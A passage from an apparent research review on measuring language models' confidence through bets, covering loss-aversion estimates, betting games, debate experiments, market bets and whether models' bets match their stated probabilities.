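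This preference would distort matching probabilities. Someone who is 80% sure but would rather bet on her own answer than on an 80% lottery should name a number above 0.80, and someone who is 50% sure but prefers the 50% lottery should name one below 0.50, so the reported probabilities would be too far apart. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* gives the example of a person who thinks she has a 60% chance of finishing in the top half on a task but would rather bet on that than on a random device with a 70% chance of paying.

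The cause of the preference is less certain. Klein, Cerully and colleagues (2010), in *Ability, chance, and ambiguity aversion*, note that most tests of the competence explanation didn't separate it from a liking for control. In *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty*, a task offers control if people can learn to do it, and a person is competent only if she has learned. A language model has no obvious reason to care about control or competence, but it could have picked up the preference from human writing. A researcher could check whether a model has the preference by letting it choose between betting on its own answer and betting on a lottery whose chance of winning equals its stated confidence.

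### Lottery choices by language models

Dienes and Seth note that simple machine-learning algorithms can learn to bet profitably without being conscious. Researchers who offer bets to language models usually want only a probability, but they need to know the model's attitude to risk to infer one from its stake. They usually measure this attitude by offering the model gambles with known probabilities, so that any reluctance to bet can't come from doubt about an answer.

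For a gamble with equal chances of a gain and a loss, λ is the gain divided by the largest loss the bettor will accept. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) measured λ this way for ChatGPT and Qwen, keeping the gain fixed at $6. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, its λ lies between 6/5 and 6/4, and the researchers use the midpoint, 1.35.

Recent estimates suggest that models are much less loss-averse than people. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted nine models' choices with prospect theory, the standard psychological theory of risky choice. Estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with 2.25 in the classic study of people and 1.96 in a recent meta-analysis. For GPT-5 nano, λ was barely above 1. The models treated gains and losses asymmetrically when they rated outcomes one at a time, but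 not when they made choices. A model's description of how bad a loss would be is therefore a poor guide to how it will bet. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found λ close to 1 in the reasoning versions of Qwen3 under neutral conditions.

However, a single number doesn't describe every model. In the nine-model study, prospect theory fitted Llama 4 Maverick's choices poorly. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found λ above 1 in some models and below 1 in others. It also found models whose choices didn't fit the theory's basic assumptions, so no value of λ would correct their stakes.

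*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, in which 20 models and 360 people chose between pairs of gambles. The models fell into two groups. The choices of reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal bettor that maximizes its average payoff. For conversational models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. For people the correlation was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the ideal. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the exact figures may not hold for other bets. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also all released newer models since.

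The conversational models also changed their choices often when the researchers swapped the order of the gambles, described them as losses instead of gains, or asked for an explanation, while the reasoning models hardly did. Training in mathematical reasoning seems to be the main cause of this difference, since the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the reasoning models and the ordinary version like the conversational ones. A prompt that gives a model a persona, such as a cautious accountant, could plausibly shift its choices too.

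Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with a record of past results. For example, the model might see a list of 20 payoffs, 15 of $100 and 5 of zero. This moved the conversational models' choices much further from the ideal bettor's, but usually had only a modest effect on reasoning models. A model that bets over many rounds may also see a record of its wins and losses, so its stakes could change even if its confidence doesn't. Ge and colleagues' evidence for this is indirect, because their models read the results of gambles they hadn't chosen. Todasco's models did bet over several rounds, but their bankrolls grew as they played, which makes it hard to separate a change in risk attitude from the effect of having more to bet.

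### What happens to the implied probability

The table shows how these values of λ would affect two kinds of bet for a bettor that is linear apart from its loss aversion.

| Source of the estimate | λ | Lowest probability at which it accepts an even-odds bet | Best quadratic stake when 70% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the nine language models | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| No loss aversion | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
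| Highest of the nine language models | 1.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| People, recent meta-analysis | 1.96 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| People, classic estimate | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| People, Fleming and Dolan's average | 2.74 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

An analyst who reads the quadratic stake as a probability would call most of these bettors underconfident, even though each one's belief is exactly 0.70. Steyvers and Peters similarly point out that people's apparent over- or underconfidence can be the best response to the rewards on offer. Loss aversion should cause smaller errors of this kind in language models than in people, if models bet on their own answers as they bet on lotteries.

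A model's lottery choices can also help an analyst interpret an intermediate stake at even odds. If a reasoning model values points almost linearly in lotteries but stakes 70 out of 100 points on its own answer, it is probably treating the stake as a confidence rating rather than avoiding risk.

The main worry with conversational models is that their risk attitude changes with the wording of the prompt. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer and a new prompt raises its loss aversion, λ, from 1.4 to 1.6. Its threshold for betting at even odds rises from 0.58 to 0.62, so its best stake drops from the cap to the minimum. If the minimum is zero, the implied probability (stake divided by cap) falls from 1 to 0. Under the quadratic rule, the same change in λ would lower the stake only from 0.52 to 0.48.

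## How well models' bets track what turns out right

The size of a model's bet depends on its attitude to risk and the wording of the prompt, but it could still show which answers are likely to be right. In Todasco's betting game, larger bets won more often, but converting their size into a probability always gave a number that was far too low. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the models' bets on winning were far too high.

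### Coins staked on other models' answers

Todasco used GPT-5 to write 100 questions in mathematics and logic, such as whether 443 is a prime number, and checked the answers with code. Six models answered all 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two DeepSeek models each got 90 to 97 right, while Claude 3 Haiku got 38 and Gemma 2 2B got 22.

The bettors were Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max. They were given each question and a short description of each answering model, without its name or its answer, and predicted whether it would answer correctly. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and each bettor made 150 predictions per round. It could stake up to 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds, with its total stakes limited to its bankroll, which began at 1,000,000. It was prompted to finish with as many coins as possible. After each of the first three rounds, it was shown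 which predictions had been right and its updated bankroll.

In a control condition, the same three models made the same predictions without betting. Each model played three times in each condition, for a total of 5,400 predictions with bets and 5,400 without.

The table gives the accuracy of the predictions by stake size, along with the probabilities an analyst would infer. The last column applies the Kelly rule for a single bet to the opening bankroll.

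| Stake in coins | Bets | Right | Accuracy | Stake over cap | Kelly rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 644 | 73.9% | 0.00–0.01 | 0.500–0.501 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 1,710 | 76.0% | 0.01–0.10 | 0.501–0.505 |
| 10,001–39,999 | 2,110 | 1,879 | 89.1% | 0.10–0.40 | 0.505–0.520 |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 168 | 98.8% | 0.40–1.00 | 0.520–0.550 |

Dividing a stake of 40,000 coins by the cap gives a probability of 0.40, and the Kelly rule gives 0.52. Answers with bets of that size or larger were right 98.8% of the time. The smallest bets convert to probabilities close to zero by the first method and close to 0.50 by the second, but nearly three-quarters of those answers were right.

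These counts imply an expected calibration error of at least 0.58. Even if every stake had been at the top of its band, the average stake would have been 0.23 of the cap, while 81.5% of the predictions were right, and the expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The Kelly rule does better only because it never gives less than 0.50. The shared budget limited the average stake to 1/150 of the bankroll, which the single-bet formula converts to a probability of 0.503.

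### How good the ranking was

Accuracy rises with each larger band of bets, and Todasco concludes that stakes provide a clear confidence signal. The signal is strongest for the largest bets, but bets of 40,000 coins or more made up only 3% of the total. If each band counts as one level of confidence, the AUROC is only about 0.62. Accepting only predictions with more than 10,000 coins on them would keep 42% of the predictions, and 89.8% of those would be right, compared with 75.4% of the rest.

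Some of this pattern comes from combining all four rounds. Accuracy rose from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last, as the bettors learned from the results. Their bankrolls also grew, which raised the largest possible average stake from 6,667 coins to about 29,000. A bettor that divided its money equally among the predictions in every round would therefore have staked more in the rounds where it was more accurate, even though its stakes couldn't show which predictions within a round were more likely to be right.

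The bettors could also do well by judging the answering models without judging the questions. A bettor that always predicted that the four strong models would be right and the two weak ones wrong would be correct 86.2% of the time, more often than the actual bettors were on average. This rule was easy to guess because the descriptions gave the models' approximate sizes, and the two weak models had about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. A bettor that followed the rule and staked more on the strong models would win 94% of its large bets and 70% of its small ones, which is close to the pattern in the table.

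The bankrolls give some evidence that stakes were informative within a round. In its first run, Qwen got 76.7% of its first-round predictions right, which could have increased its money by at most 53% with equal stakes. Instead its money roughly doubled, from 1.0 to 2.0 million coins, so it must have staked nearly everything, with at least 97% of the coins on predictions that turned out right. Most of the gain could have come from backing the strong models, though. In most of the rounds that Grok and Mistral played, they gained no more than they would have by splitting the whole bankroll equally across their predictions. Their stakes could still have been informative, because they may have left some of the money unstaked.

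### Accuracy with and without betting

The models were right 81.5% of the time when they bet and 79.1% when they didn't. Todasco compared nine runs with betting to nine without and reports p = .089, so a difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time if betting had no effect. Accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points for Grok, 2 for Qwen and 1 for Mistral.

One bad control run accounts for much of the difference. In that run, Mistral predicted that DeepSeek R1, the best of the six answering models, would be right on only 37% of the questions, and Mistral's overall accuracy was 72.0%. Without that run, the control average would be 80.0%.

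The difference in learning was larger. Accuracy improved by 12.0 percentage points from the first round to the last with betting and by 2.9 points without it (p = .011). But the betting runs started 4.1 points lower, which left more room to improve, and finished 4.9 points higher. Todasco suggests that a falling balance may get a model's attention better than a list of wrong predictions. One prompt also called the model a careful forecaster and the other an expert gambler, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the stakes.

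Todasco calls the study a pilot and ran it by hand through web interfaces. In three of the nine betting runs, the total stakes exceeded the bankroll by about 0.2%. The questions were all of the same kind, with definite answers. The main limitation here is that the bettors were predicting other models' answers. A model can predict that a 2-billion-parameter system will be bad at finding large primes and still be unable to predict its own errors.

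### Debaters who bet on winning

In early 2025, Prasad and Nguyen had ten models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and QwQ-32B, bet on their own performance in debates. The models held 60 debates in pairs on six policy motions, such as whether governments should regulate space activities rather than run them. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, it placed a private bet from 0 to 100 and wrote down its reasons. The two sides wrote their speeches for each round at the same time, so neither had seen the other's latest speech when it bet.

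The bets averaged 72.9 after the opening speeches, 77.7 after the rebuttals and 83.3 after the closing speeches. Every model's opening average was at least 65. Nine of the ten models raised their bets significantly by the end, and Gemma 3 27B's average rose the most, from 67.5 to 88.3. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose average went from 65.4 to 64.0.

Prasad and Nguyen couldn't reliably check these bets against the results because they had no reliable way to decide who won each debate. They tried a jury of six AI judges, but it was unanimous in only 23 of the 60 debates and chose the side opposing the motion 71.7% of the time. They therefore based their main findings on a test that doesn't need a judge.

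### Two chances that must sum to 100

Exactly one side wins a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100%, and calibrated bets would average 50 over many debates. The final bets averaged 83.3, which is 33.3 points too high. If the bets are probabilities, their calibration error was at least 0.23 after the opening speeches and at least 0.33 at the end, no matter which side a perfect judge would have picked.

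The test does not measure discrimination, because without reliable verdicts there is no way to tell whether a debater that bet 95 won more often than one that bet 70.

Prasad and Nguyen put more emphasis on the 61.7% of debates in which both sides' closing bets were above 75. Two calibrated forecasters with different information can both be 75% sure of opposite outcomes, so calling this impossible is too strong for a single debate. The debaters' information did differ slightly, because each knew its own latest speech but not its opponent's.

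However, calibrated debaters can both be at least 75% sure of winning in at most a third of debates. Whenever both are that sure, one of them is wrong, and calibration requires at least three right forecasts at that level for every wrong one. The winner of the same debate supplies one of the three, so the other two must come from two other debates in which only the winner was that sure. The observed share of 61.7% is nearly twice the limit, so differences in information can't explain it.

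The researchers also had each model debate a copy of itself, again in 60 debates per condition.

| Condition | Opening bet | After rebuttal | Closing bet | Both sides above 75 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies, with a prompt giving the chance as 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Copies, with public bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

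In all the debates between copies, each model was told in its prompt that its opponent was an equally competent copy of itself. The opening bets still averaged 64.1, and they rose about as much as in the debates between different models. The shares of debates with both sides above 75 were 35.0% and 33.3%, close to the limit of one third, so they are weak evidence of overconfidence on their own. The averages of about 75 are much stronger evidence.

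When the prompt also gave the chance of winning as exactly 50%, o3-mini bet 50 every time, at the start and the end. But the models' average bet rose from 50.0 to 57.1, so reading the debate moved some models away from the probability in the prompt. The low opening average doesn't show better judgement, because a model only had to repeat the number it was given.

Two changes to the prompt reduced the rise in models' bets. Asking models to think about why they might lose as well as why they might win limited the rise to 3.1 points, from an average of 67.0 to 70.1. When the researchers falsely told models that their opponent was a highly skilled debater, the average bet rose from 63.9 to 70.6. Both final averages were still about 20 points too high.

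For comparison, the researchers cite a 2007 study by Meer and Van Wesep, in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. The debaters' estimates varied far more than the models' bets, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for opening bets in debates between different models.

The excess also appears without betting or debate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for their confidence in each of the four options on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, the four confidences added up to roughly 198% to 315% on average, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When the option came from the user, the totals were between 135% and 243%. In both the debates and these questions, models seem to leave too little probability for the alternatives when they consider one possibility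 at a time.

### What the debaters knew about the payoff

In the public condition, Prasad and Nguyen asked models for a bet from 0 to 100 "indicating how likely you think you are to win this debate." The instruction, printed in the paper's appendix, states no payoff. The bet is therefore effectively a confidence rating, which supports reading the number directly as a probability.

However, the paper gives betting rules elsewhere, in a prompt for another model that evaluated the debaters' reasoning. According to that prompt, each debater starts with 100 tokens, and the loser's bet goes to the winner. If a debater bets *s*, its opponent bets *t*, and its chance of winning is *p*, its expected gain is

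$$pt - (1-p)s$$

A debater's winnings depend on what its opponent bets, and its own bet only determines how much it can lose. A debater that wants more tokens should therefore bet nothing, even if it is certain to win. The prompt could also mean that the winner gets its own stake back plus an equal amount, as well as the opponent's bet. In that case the debater should bet everything if it is more than 50% sure of winning and nothing otherwise. The bet should not match the chance of winning under either reading, although according to the prompt's instructions to the evaluator, rational bets should roughly do so.

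It is unclear whether the debaters were given these rules, but at least one reasoned as if it had been. In a debate against a copy of itself, it predicted a high bet from its opponent and bet the maximum to get the largest "dividend," so its bet did not express a probability. Under the simpler reading of the rules, the bet was also a mistake, because raising its own bet would not have increased its winnings.

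It is also unclear what the models were told in the public condition. According to the main text, the prompt told them that they were debating equals, which only implied that each side had a 50% chance. If so, publicity made almost no difference, since the average opening bet was 63.5 in public and 64.1 in private. But the prompt printed in the appendix also states that the chance is exactly 50%. If the models saw that sentence, the 63.5 should be compared with the private average of 50.0, and making the bets public raised them by 13.5 points.

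### Bets and the reasons written beside them

Prasad and Nguyen used Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare each bet with the private reasons the debater wrote for it, and to judge whether the bet was higher than those reasons implied, lower, or in line with them. The clearest cases are those where the debater stated its chance of winning as a number.

| Condition | Reasons containing a number | Of these, bet too high | Of these, bet too low |
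|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 39.3% | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| Copies of the same model | 51.6% | 14.8% | 2.7% |
| Copies, with a prompt giving the chance as 50% | 42.9% | 13.9% | 2.0% |
| Copies, with public bets | 43.2% | 15.7% | 4.8% |

The researchers take these mismatches as a warning that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it decides. In one example, a debater called the contest very close, then chose to bet a little more than 50 to show its confidence. Pal and colleagues report a more striking mismatch in a prediction market, where models often bet against their own high-confidence predictions.

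Mismatches between the debaters' bets and their stated reasons can explain little of their overconfidence. In debates between different models, where the bets were furthest above 50, only 2.9% of the bets accompanied by a written estimate were too high for the reasons given, and more than twice as many were too low. The written estimates must therefore have been about as inflated as the bets. An analyst would expect this if the models were treating the bet as a rating.

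The comparison has some weaknesses. Each debater wrote its reasons and its bet in the same reply, so it could easily make them consistent. The evaluator was one of the ten debaters. In most conditions, more than half of the reasons contained no number, so the evaluator had to interpret their wording. The researchers also excluded bets of 10 or less, so the analysis leaves out the most cautious bets.

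### Bets on a model's own answers

Wang's 2026 experiment is closer to the original idea because the models bet on their own answers. The full set had 5,000 questions in eight areas, including arithmetic, logic and social reasoning. The prompt stated that the models would win or lose the 1 to 10 points they staked. The newest of the sixteen models date from 2025, as do the newest models that bet in the other two experiments.

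After converting the bets to a scale from 0 to 1, Wang found calibration errors from 0.083 for the best model to 0.526 for the worst. The best result is respectable for a conversion that ignores the payoff. But the Brier score, for which lower is better, averaged 0.315, and assigning 0.50 to every answer would have scored 0.25. The bets could still have tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

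Wang's main evidence for calling all sixteen models overconfident is the MIRROR gap, which doesn't depend on the size of the bets. The gap is the difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and its accuracy when it simply answers the question, averaged over the eight areas. The sixteen models averaged about 58% accuracy with betting and 42% without. This difference shows that the betting prompt changed the answers or how the grader scored them, but not that the models bet too much.

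To find out how much of the difference came from the reply format, Wang gave three models 200 of the questions with a third prompt. This prompt required the same layout as the betting prompt but asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 10 instead of a bet.

| Model | Plain question | Answer with rating | Answer with bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 52.0% | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.4% | 63.0% | 72.8% |
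| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 56.6% | 64.8% |

Asking for a bet rather than a rating raised accuracy by an average of 10.1 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points in Todasco's game. If the effect is real, researchers who want to know how sure a model is of its ordinary answers should collect those answers before asking for bets. The result comes from only three models and 200 questions, so it needs replication. Mistral Large's accuracy with betting was 74.6% on these questions but 46.2% on the full set, so the choice of questions matters a great deal.

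Wang also tested whether bets respond to feedback by giving fifteen models feedback on their answers in one area, then having them bet on questions from that area and an unrelated one. If the models had learned something about their own ability, their bets in the two areas should have diverged. For ten of the models, the average difference was less than 0.03. Todasco's bettors did improve with feedback, but they had the easier task of learning which of six other models were weak.

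Irrelevant wording changed the bets of at least one model. When Wang began questions with a claim that experts agreed, Llama 3.1 8B's average bet moved by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The added text was meant to change the model's confidence without changing whether its answer was right. With a shift that large, bets from differently worded prompts would not be comparable.

### Stakes from a trained network

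Researchers can also train the betting rule instead of prompting a model for a bet. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) combined the predictions of several models, giving more weight to those with larger stakes. Each model gave a probability for every possible answer. A small network then calculated the model's stake from its internal activations. The researchers trained this network on the payouts from earlier questions.

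In the standard version of such a game, a model's winnings are its stake multiplied by the difference between its score and the stake-weighted average score. As with a single bet at even odds, the best stake is then usually either the maximum or nothing. Luo and colleagues compare the model only with the others and charge it for the square of its stake. If *A* is the amount by which a model expects to outscore the others, *w* is its stake and *c* is a constant, the expected payoff is

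$$wA - cw^2$$

The best stake is *A*/(2*c*), or zero if the model expects to do worse than the others. With *c* = 0.5, a model that expects a score of 0.9 when the others average 0.7 should stake 0.2. On an easy question where every model expects a score of 0.98, each should stake nothing, even though it is almost certain of its answer.

The stakes therefore measure a model's expected advantage over the others, and they are useful for that purpose. On four sets of questions and one set of forecasts, the combined predictions were about as good as those from methods that give a central system access to every model's internal data. But reading a stake of zero as a lack of confidence would be most misleading on questions that are easy for all the models.

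## Whether models bet in line with the confidence they state

In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, models wrote their chance of winning next to a bet, and the two numbers usually agreed. Each model wrote both numbers in the same reply, so it could easily make them match. A harder test is to ask for the confidence in one conversation and the bet in another. If the two still agree, the bet is an indirect way of getting the stated confidence, but if they differ, at most one can be the model's probability of being correct.

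### Confidence scores and fair odds

In a 2025 study in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, Pawitan and Holmes ran this test on three 2024 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2. The models answered 187 yes-or-no questions about causation. One question was whether a nurse's carelessness had caused the premature death of a man who was already dying of cancer. In one session, they asked each model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. In another, they asked for fair betting odds that its answer was correct, and told it that a person could either bet a dollar at those odds or force the model to bet a dollar against them. This is close to de Finetti's procedure, since the model has to set the odds without knowing which side of the bet it will get.

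A confidence score of 95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1 in favour. GPT-4o gave a score of 95 or more on 40% of the questions, but odds of 1 to 1 on 55%. GPT-4 Turbo gave odds of 1 to 1 on 22% and lower odds on the rest, while Mistral nearly always gave odds above 1. To compare the models, the researchers inverted odds below 1 and counted anything above 2 as high.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral Large 2 |
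|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 95 or more | 40% | 78% | 86% |
| Odds above 2, after inversion | 17% | 78% | 95% |
| Accuracy with odds above 2 | 87% | 72% | 70% |
| Accuracy with odds of 2 or less | 65% | 63% | 44% |
| Score of 95 or more, among answers with odds above 2 | 87% | 80% | 85% |
| Score of 95 or more, among answers with odds of 2 or less | 30% | 68% | 89% |

Only GPT-4o's odds had a statistically significant link with accuracy or with its confidence scores. Mistral's lack of a significant link with accuracy means little, because the model gave odds of 2 or less on only about nine questions.

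Even GPT-4o often gave odds that conflicted with its stated confidence. On about a quarter of the questions (30% of the 83% with low odds), it gave a score of 95 or more in one session and odds that implied a probability of at most 0.67 in the other. The share was 15% for GPT-4 Turbo and 4% for Mistral, which gave high odds on almost every question.

Pawitan and Holmes suspect that GPT-4o misunderstood the request. Given a shorter prompt that asked only for fair odds, it gave 1 to 1 on 81% of the questions, then kept 96% of its initial answers when asked to reconsider. Keeping an answer can be consistent with even odds, because on a yes-or-no question the other answer is just as doubtful. But GPT-4 Turbo kept only 12% of its answers after giving the same odds with the longer prompt. GPT-4o may have taken "fair odds" to mean even odds, as with a fair coin.

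### What the inversion assumes

Inverting odds below 1 assumes that no model ever gives its own answer less than an even chance of being right. This assumption matters most for GPT-4 Turbo, which never gave odds above 1 to 1, so all its high odds come from the inversion. If its original replies were odds in favour, it gave 78% of its answers less than a one-in-three chance of being right. Of those answers, 72% were right.

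GPT-4 Turbo's later behaviour supports inverting its odds. When the researchers asked it to reconsider, it kept 44% of the answers to which it had given low odds, but only 12% of those to which it had given even odds. If the low odds had expressed doubt, it should have kept a smaller share of the low-odds answers. The inverted odds are still a poor measure of confidence, since the model gave up more than half of the answers that were at least 67% likely to be correct according to those odds.

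GPT-4o gave odds both above and below 1, so some of its low odds could have been real doubt. The models had to answer without explaining themselves, and a model might well doubt a hasty answer once it has to set odds on it. Inverting the odds would turn that doubt into confidence. This probably didn't happen often, because 87% of the answers with high odds were right. But a researcher who inverts odds will never find that a model is less than 50% sure of an answer, even if the model meant to express doubt.

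### Bets against market prices

A bet needs less interpretation when its amount and side are stated. Pal and colleagues collected such bets from seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open-weight models. They released the study in 2025 as *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* and retitled it when they revised it in 2026.

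The models bet on 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. All of them opened after the models' training data ended. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers measured each model's confidence in two ways. They asked it to analyse the question and state a probability, and separately asked it to reply with only "T" or "F" and compared the probabilities of the two tokens.

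Pal and colleagues then gave the model $100 to bet on "Yes" or "No" at the price implied by the Metaculus forecasts, which was 0.454 for the revenue question. They prompted the model to form its own estimate, compare that with the price, and maximize either linear or logarithmic utility. They worked out the best bet from the confidence the model had given earlier and measured how far the actual bet was from the best one. The distance runs from 0 to 200, where 200 means betting all $100 on one side when the best bet was $100 on the other.

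With logarithmic utility, most of the models did worse on this measure than a bettor that never bets, whether the researchers used stated confidence or token probabilities. The best logarithmic bets are often small, so a model can do worse than this baseline by betting too much on the right side. If a model had stated 0.554 on the revenue question, its best bet would have been $18.30 on "Yes". Betting $60 on "Yes" would put it about $42 from the best bet, while betting nothing would put it only $18.30 away.

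The direction of the bets is better evidence because it doesn't depend on their size. A model should buy "Yes" if its probability is above the price and "No" if it is below, under either kind of utility. No model bet in the direction its confidence implied more than 79% of the time. Some models, including the GPT models, often bet on the wrong side more than half the time.

The models could mostly make such bets correctly. In the coin-toss check, all but Gemma 2 9B chose the right side every time, but the right side of a fair coin is always the cheaper one. A model that always bought the cheaper side would have passed the check for direction, yet on Metaculus it would have bought "Yes" at 0.10 even if its own estimate was 0.05. Buying the cheaper side can't easily explain the mistakes of GPT-4o or the Gemini models, because they must have used the right formula, or an equivalent, to get the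 logarithmic amounts exactly right.

The directions of each model's bets under linear and logarithmic utility had a correlation of about 0.9, so the bets were clearly not random. For a model that bet "Yes" and "No" equally often, this would mean choosing the same side on about 95% of the questions. Pal and colleagues conclude that the models acted consistently but not in line with their confidence. But the two settings had the same prices and much of the same wording, so a habit or a hint in the prompt could also have produced the agreement.

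### Could the displayed price have changed the model's belief?

Pal and colleagues measured confidence before showing the price and collected bets afterward. The price summarizes the forecasts of at least 100 people, so a sensible bettor might revise its belief after seeing it. The bet could then match the new belief perfectly but look wrong when the researchers compare it with the old one.

Let *p* be the model's original probability, *q* the price and *p*′ its new probability. If the model keeps a share λ of the original difference, as in Beygelzimer and colleagues' formula, then

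$$p' - q = \lambda(p-q)$$

As long as λ is above zero, *p*′ is on the same side of the price as *p*, so the revision changes how much the model should bet but not which side it should take. For example, a model that gave a probability of 0.70 before it saw the price of 0.454 should bet $45 on "Yes" under logarithmic utility. If it revises that probability halfway to the price, to 0.577, it should bet $22.50, still on "Yes". Under linear utility, it should bet the full $100 on "Yes" in both cases.

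A model that completely adopts the price as its own probability has no reason to prefer either side. Because the prompt required a bet, the model would have to choose arbitrarily, and about half of its bets would match its original confidence. Adopting the price could therefore explain a match rate near 50%, but not one well below that.

Partial revision can still make other errors more harmful. If it shrinks the difference between a model's belief and the price from 25 percentage points to 5, a random error of 6 points is enough to move the belief to the other side of the price. But random errors can only lower the rate at which bets match stated confidence towards 50%, so a model that usually bets against its stated confidence must be making a systematic error or forming a different belief.

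The prompt's wording is one possible cause. It describes the market as inefficient, which gives the model a reason to disagree with the price. The version that Pal and colleagues print also includes a single worked example, in which the trader's probability is 0.554, ten points above the actual price, and the right bet is "Yes". A model that took this as a hint could raise its probability from 0.40 to 0.50, which would put it above the price. If all the prompts followed this pattern, they would have pushed models towards "Yes" whatever their earlier confidence. The price alone can explain bets of the wrong size, and the example might also explain why some bets were on the wrong side.

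### Betting behaviour and calibration

Pal and colleagues found little sign that better-calibrated models bet more consistently. Across the two confidence measures and two utility settings, the rank correlation between calibration and betting consistency ranged from −0.46 to 0.25. The rank correlation between forecasting accuracy, measured by the Brier score, and betting consistency ranged from 0.11 to 0.64.

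These correlations come from only seven models. With so few, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the results are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. The researchers measured calibration on a separate set of 127 questions because some of the questions used for betting had not been settled.

They also compare methods of measuring confidence across all their experiments, including tests of whether models searched for answers they were unsure of and whether models gave in when a user disagreed. Agreement across repeated samples was the most consistent method, with an average score of 0.61, against 0.47 for token probabilities and 0.36 for stated confidence. But they used sampling only in the test with user disagreement, so the figures don't show that sampled confidence would predict bets better.

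A model with well-calibrated stated confidence may still place bets that are inconsistent with it. Researchers who plan to use a model's bets therefore have to test them separately from its stated confidence.

### Can any preferences explain the decisions?

Pal and colleagues could identify the best bet only because they told the models which utility function to maximize. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, tested whether any utility function could make a model's decisions consistent with its reported probabilities. They used GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models read descriptions of patients with possible heart disease or diabetes, or of children with fever or persistent crying. In one conversation a model gave the probability of a condition, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined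 to decide.

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of a hundred patients but diagnoses it more often in those who really have it. Its decisions must reflect something about the patients that its reported probability left out. Loss aversion or caution can't explain this, because they would affect all patients with the same reported probability equally. So if the model believed the probabilities it reported and acted on them, knowing the true diagnosis should not help an analyst predict its decision once they know the reported probability.

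All 16 combinations of model and medical condition failed this test, but often by a small amount. Adding the true diagnosis improved predictions of the model's decision by 0% to 23%. More reasoning seemed to help. For GPT-5, the improvement was 3% to 16% with minimal reasoning and 0.2% to 12% with high reasoning, and it was smaller with high reasoning for every condition.

Some of these failures could occur even if every decision followed from a probability. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, a model's reported probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 0.10. The model made its decision in a separate conversation, where it may have formed a different estimate that it never reported. If that estimate was closer to the truth for some patients, the decision would contain information missing from the reported probability.

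In another test, the researchers checked whether a model became more likely to diagnose a condition as its reported probability rose. A cautious model might require a higher probability before it makes a diagnosis, but a higher probability should never make it less willing to diagnose. When the choice was between "yes" and "no", the models passed in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and condition, all except Llama 4 Scout on diabetes. Violations were more common when one of the two choices was to defer, although GPT-5 with high reasoning had none. Overall, the models' decisions usually fit the order in which their reported probabilities ranked the patients.

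Yamin and colleagues also told the models how they would score the probabilities. In one version, the penalty was the absolute difference between the reported probability *f* and the outcome. For a patient with probability *p* of having the condition, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-f) + (1-p)f = p + f(1-2p)$$

As with a stake at even odds, the expected penalty is linear in *f*, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless *p* is exactly one-half. A model trying to minimize its penalty should therefore have reported extreme probabilities. GPT-5 with high reasoning changed its reports by only about 0.06, less than they typically varied between repetitions of the same prompt. DeepSeek-R1 also changed its reports little, while Llama changed them by an average of 0.22.

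Yamin and colleagues treat small changes as a sign that a model's beliefs are stable. But a model's reports would also be stable if it ignored what the payoff rewards and just reported how likely the condition was. Some models seem to treat stakes as confidence ratings in the same way.

### The same decision with and without a bet

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder directly compared bets with other decisions in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and three sizes of Gemma 3. The models judged 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

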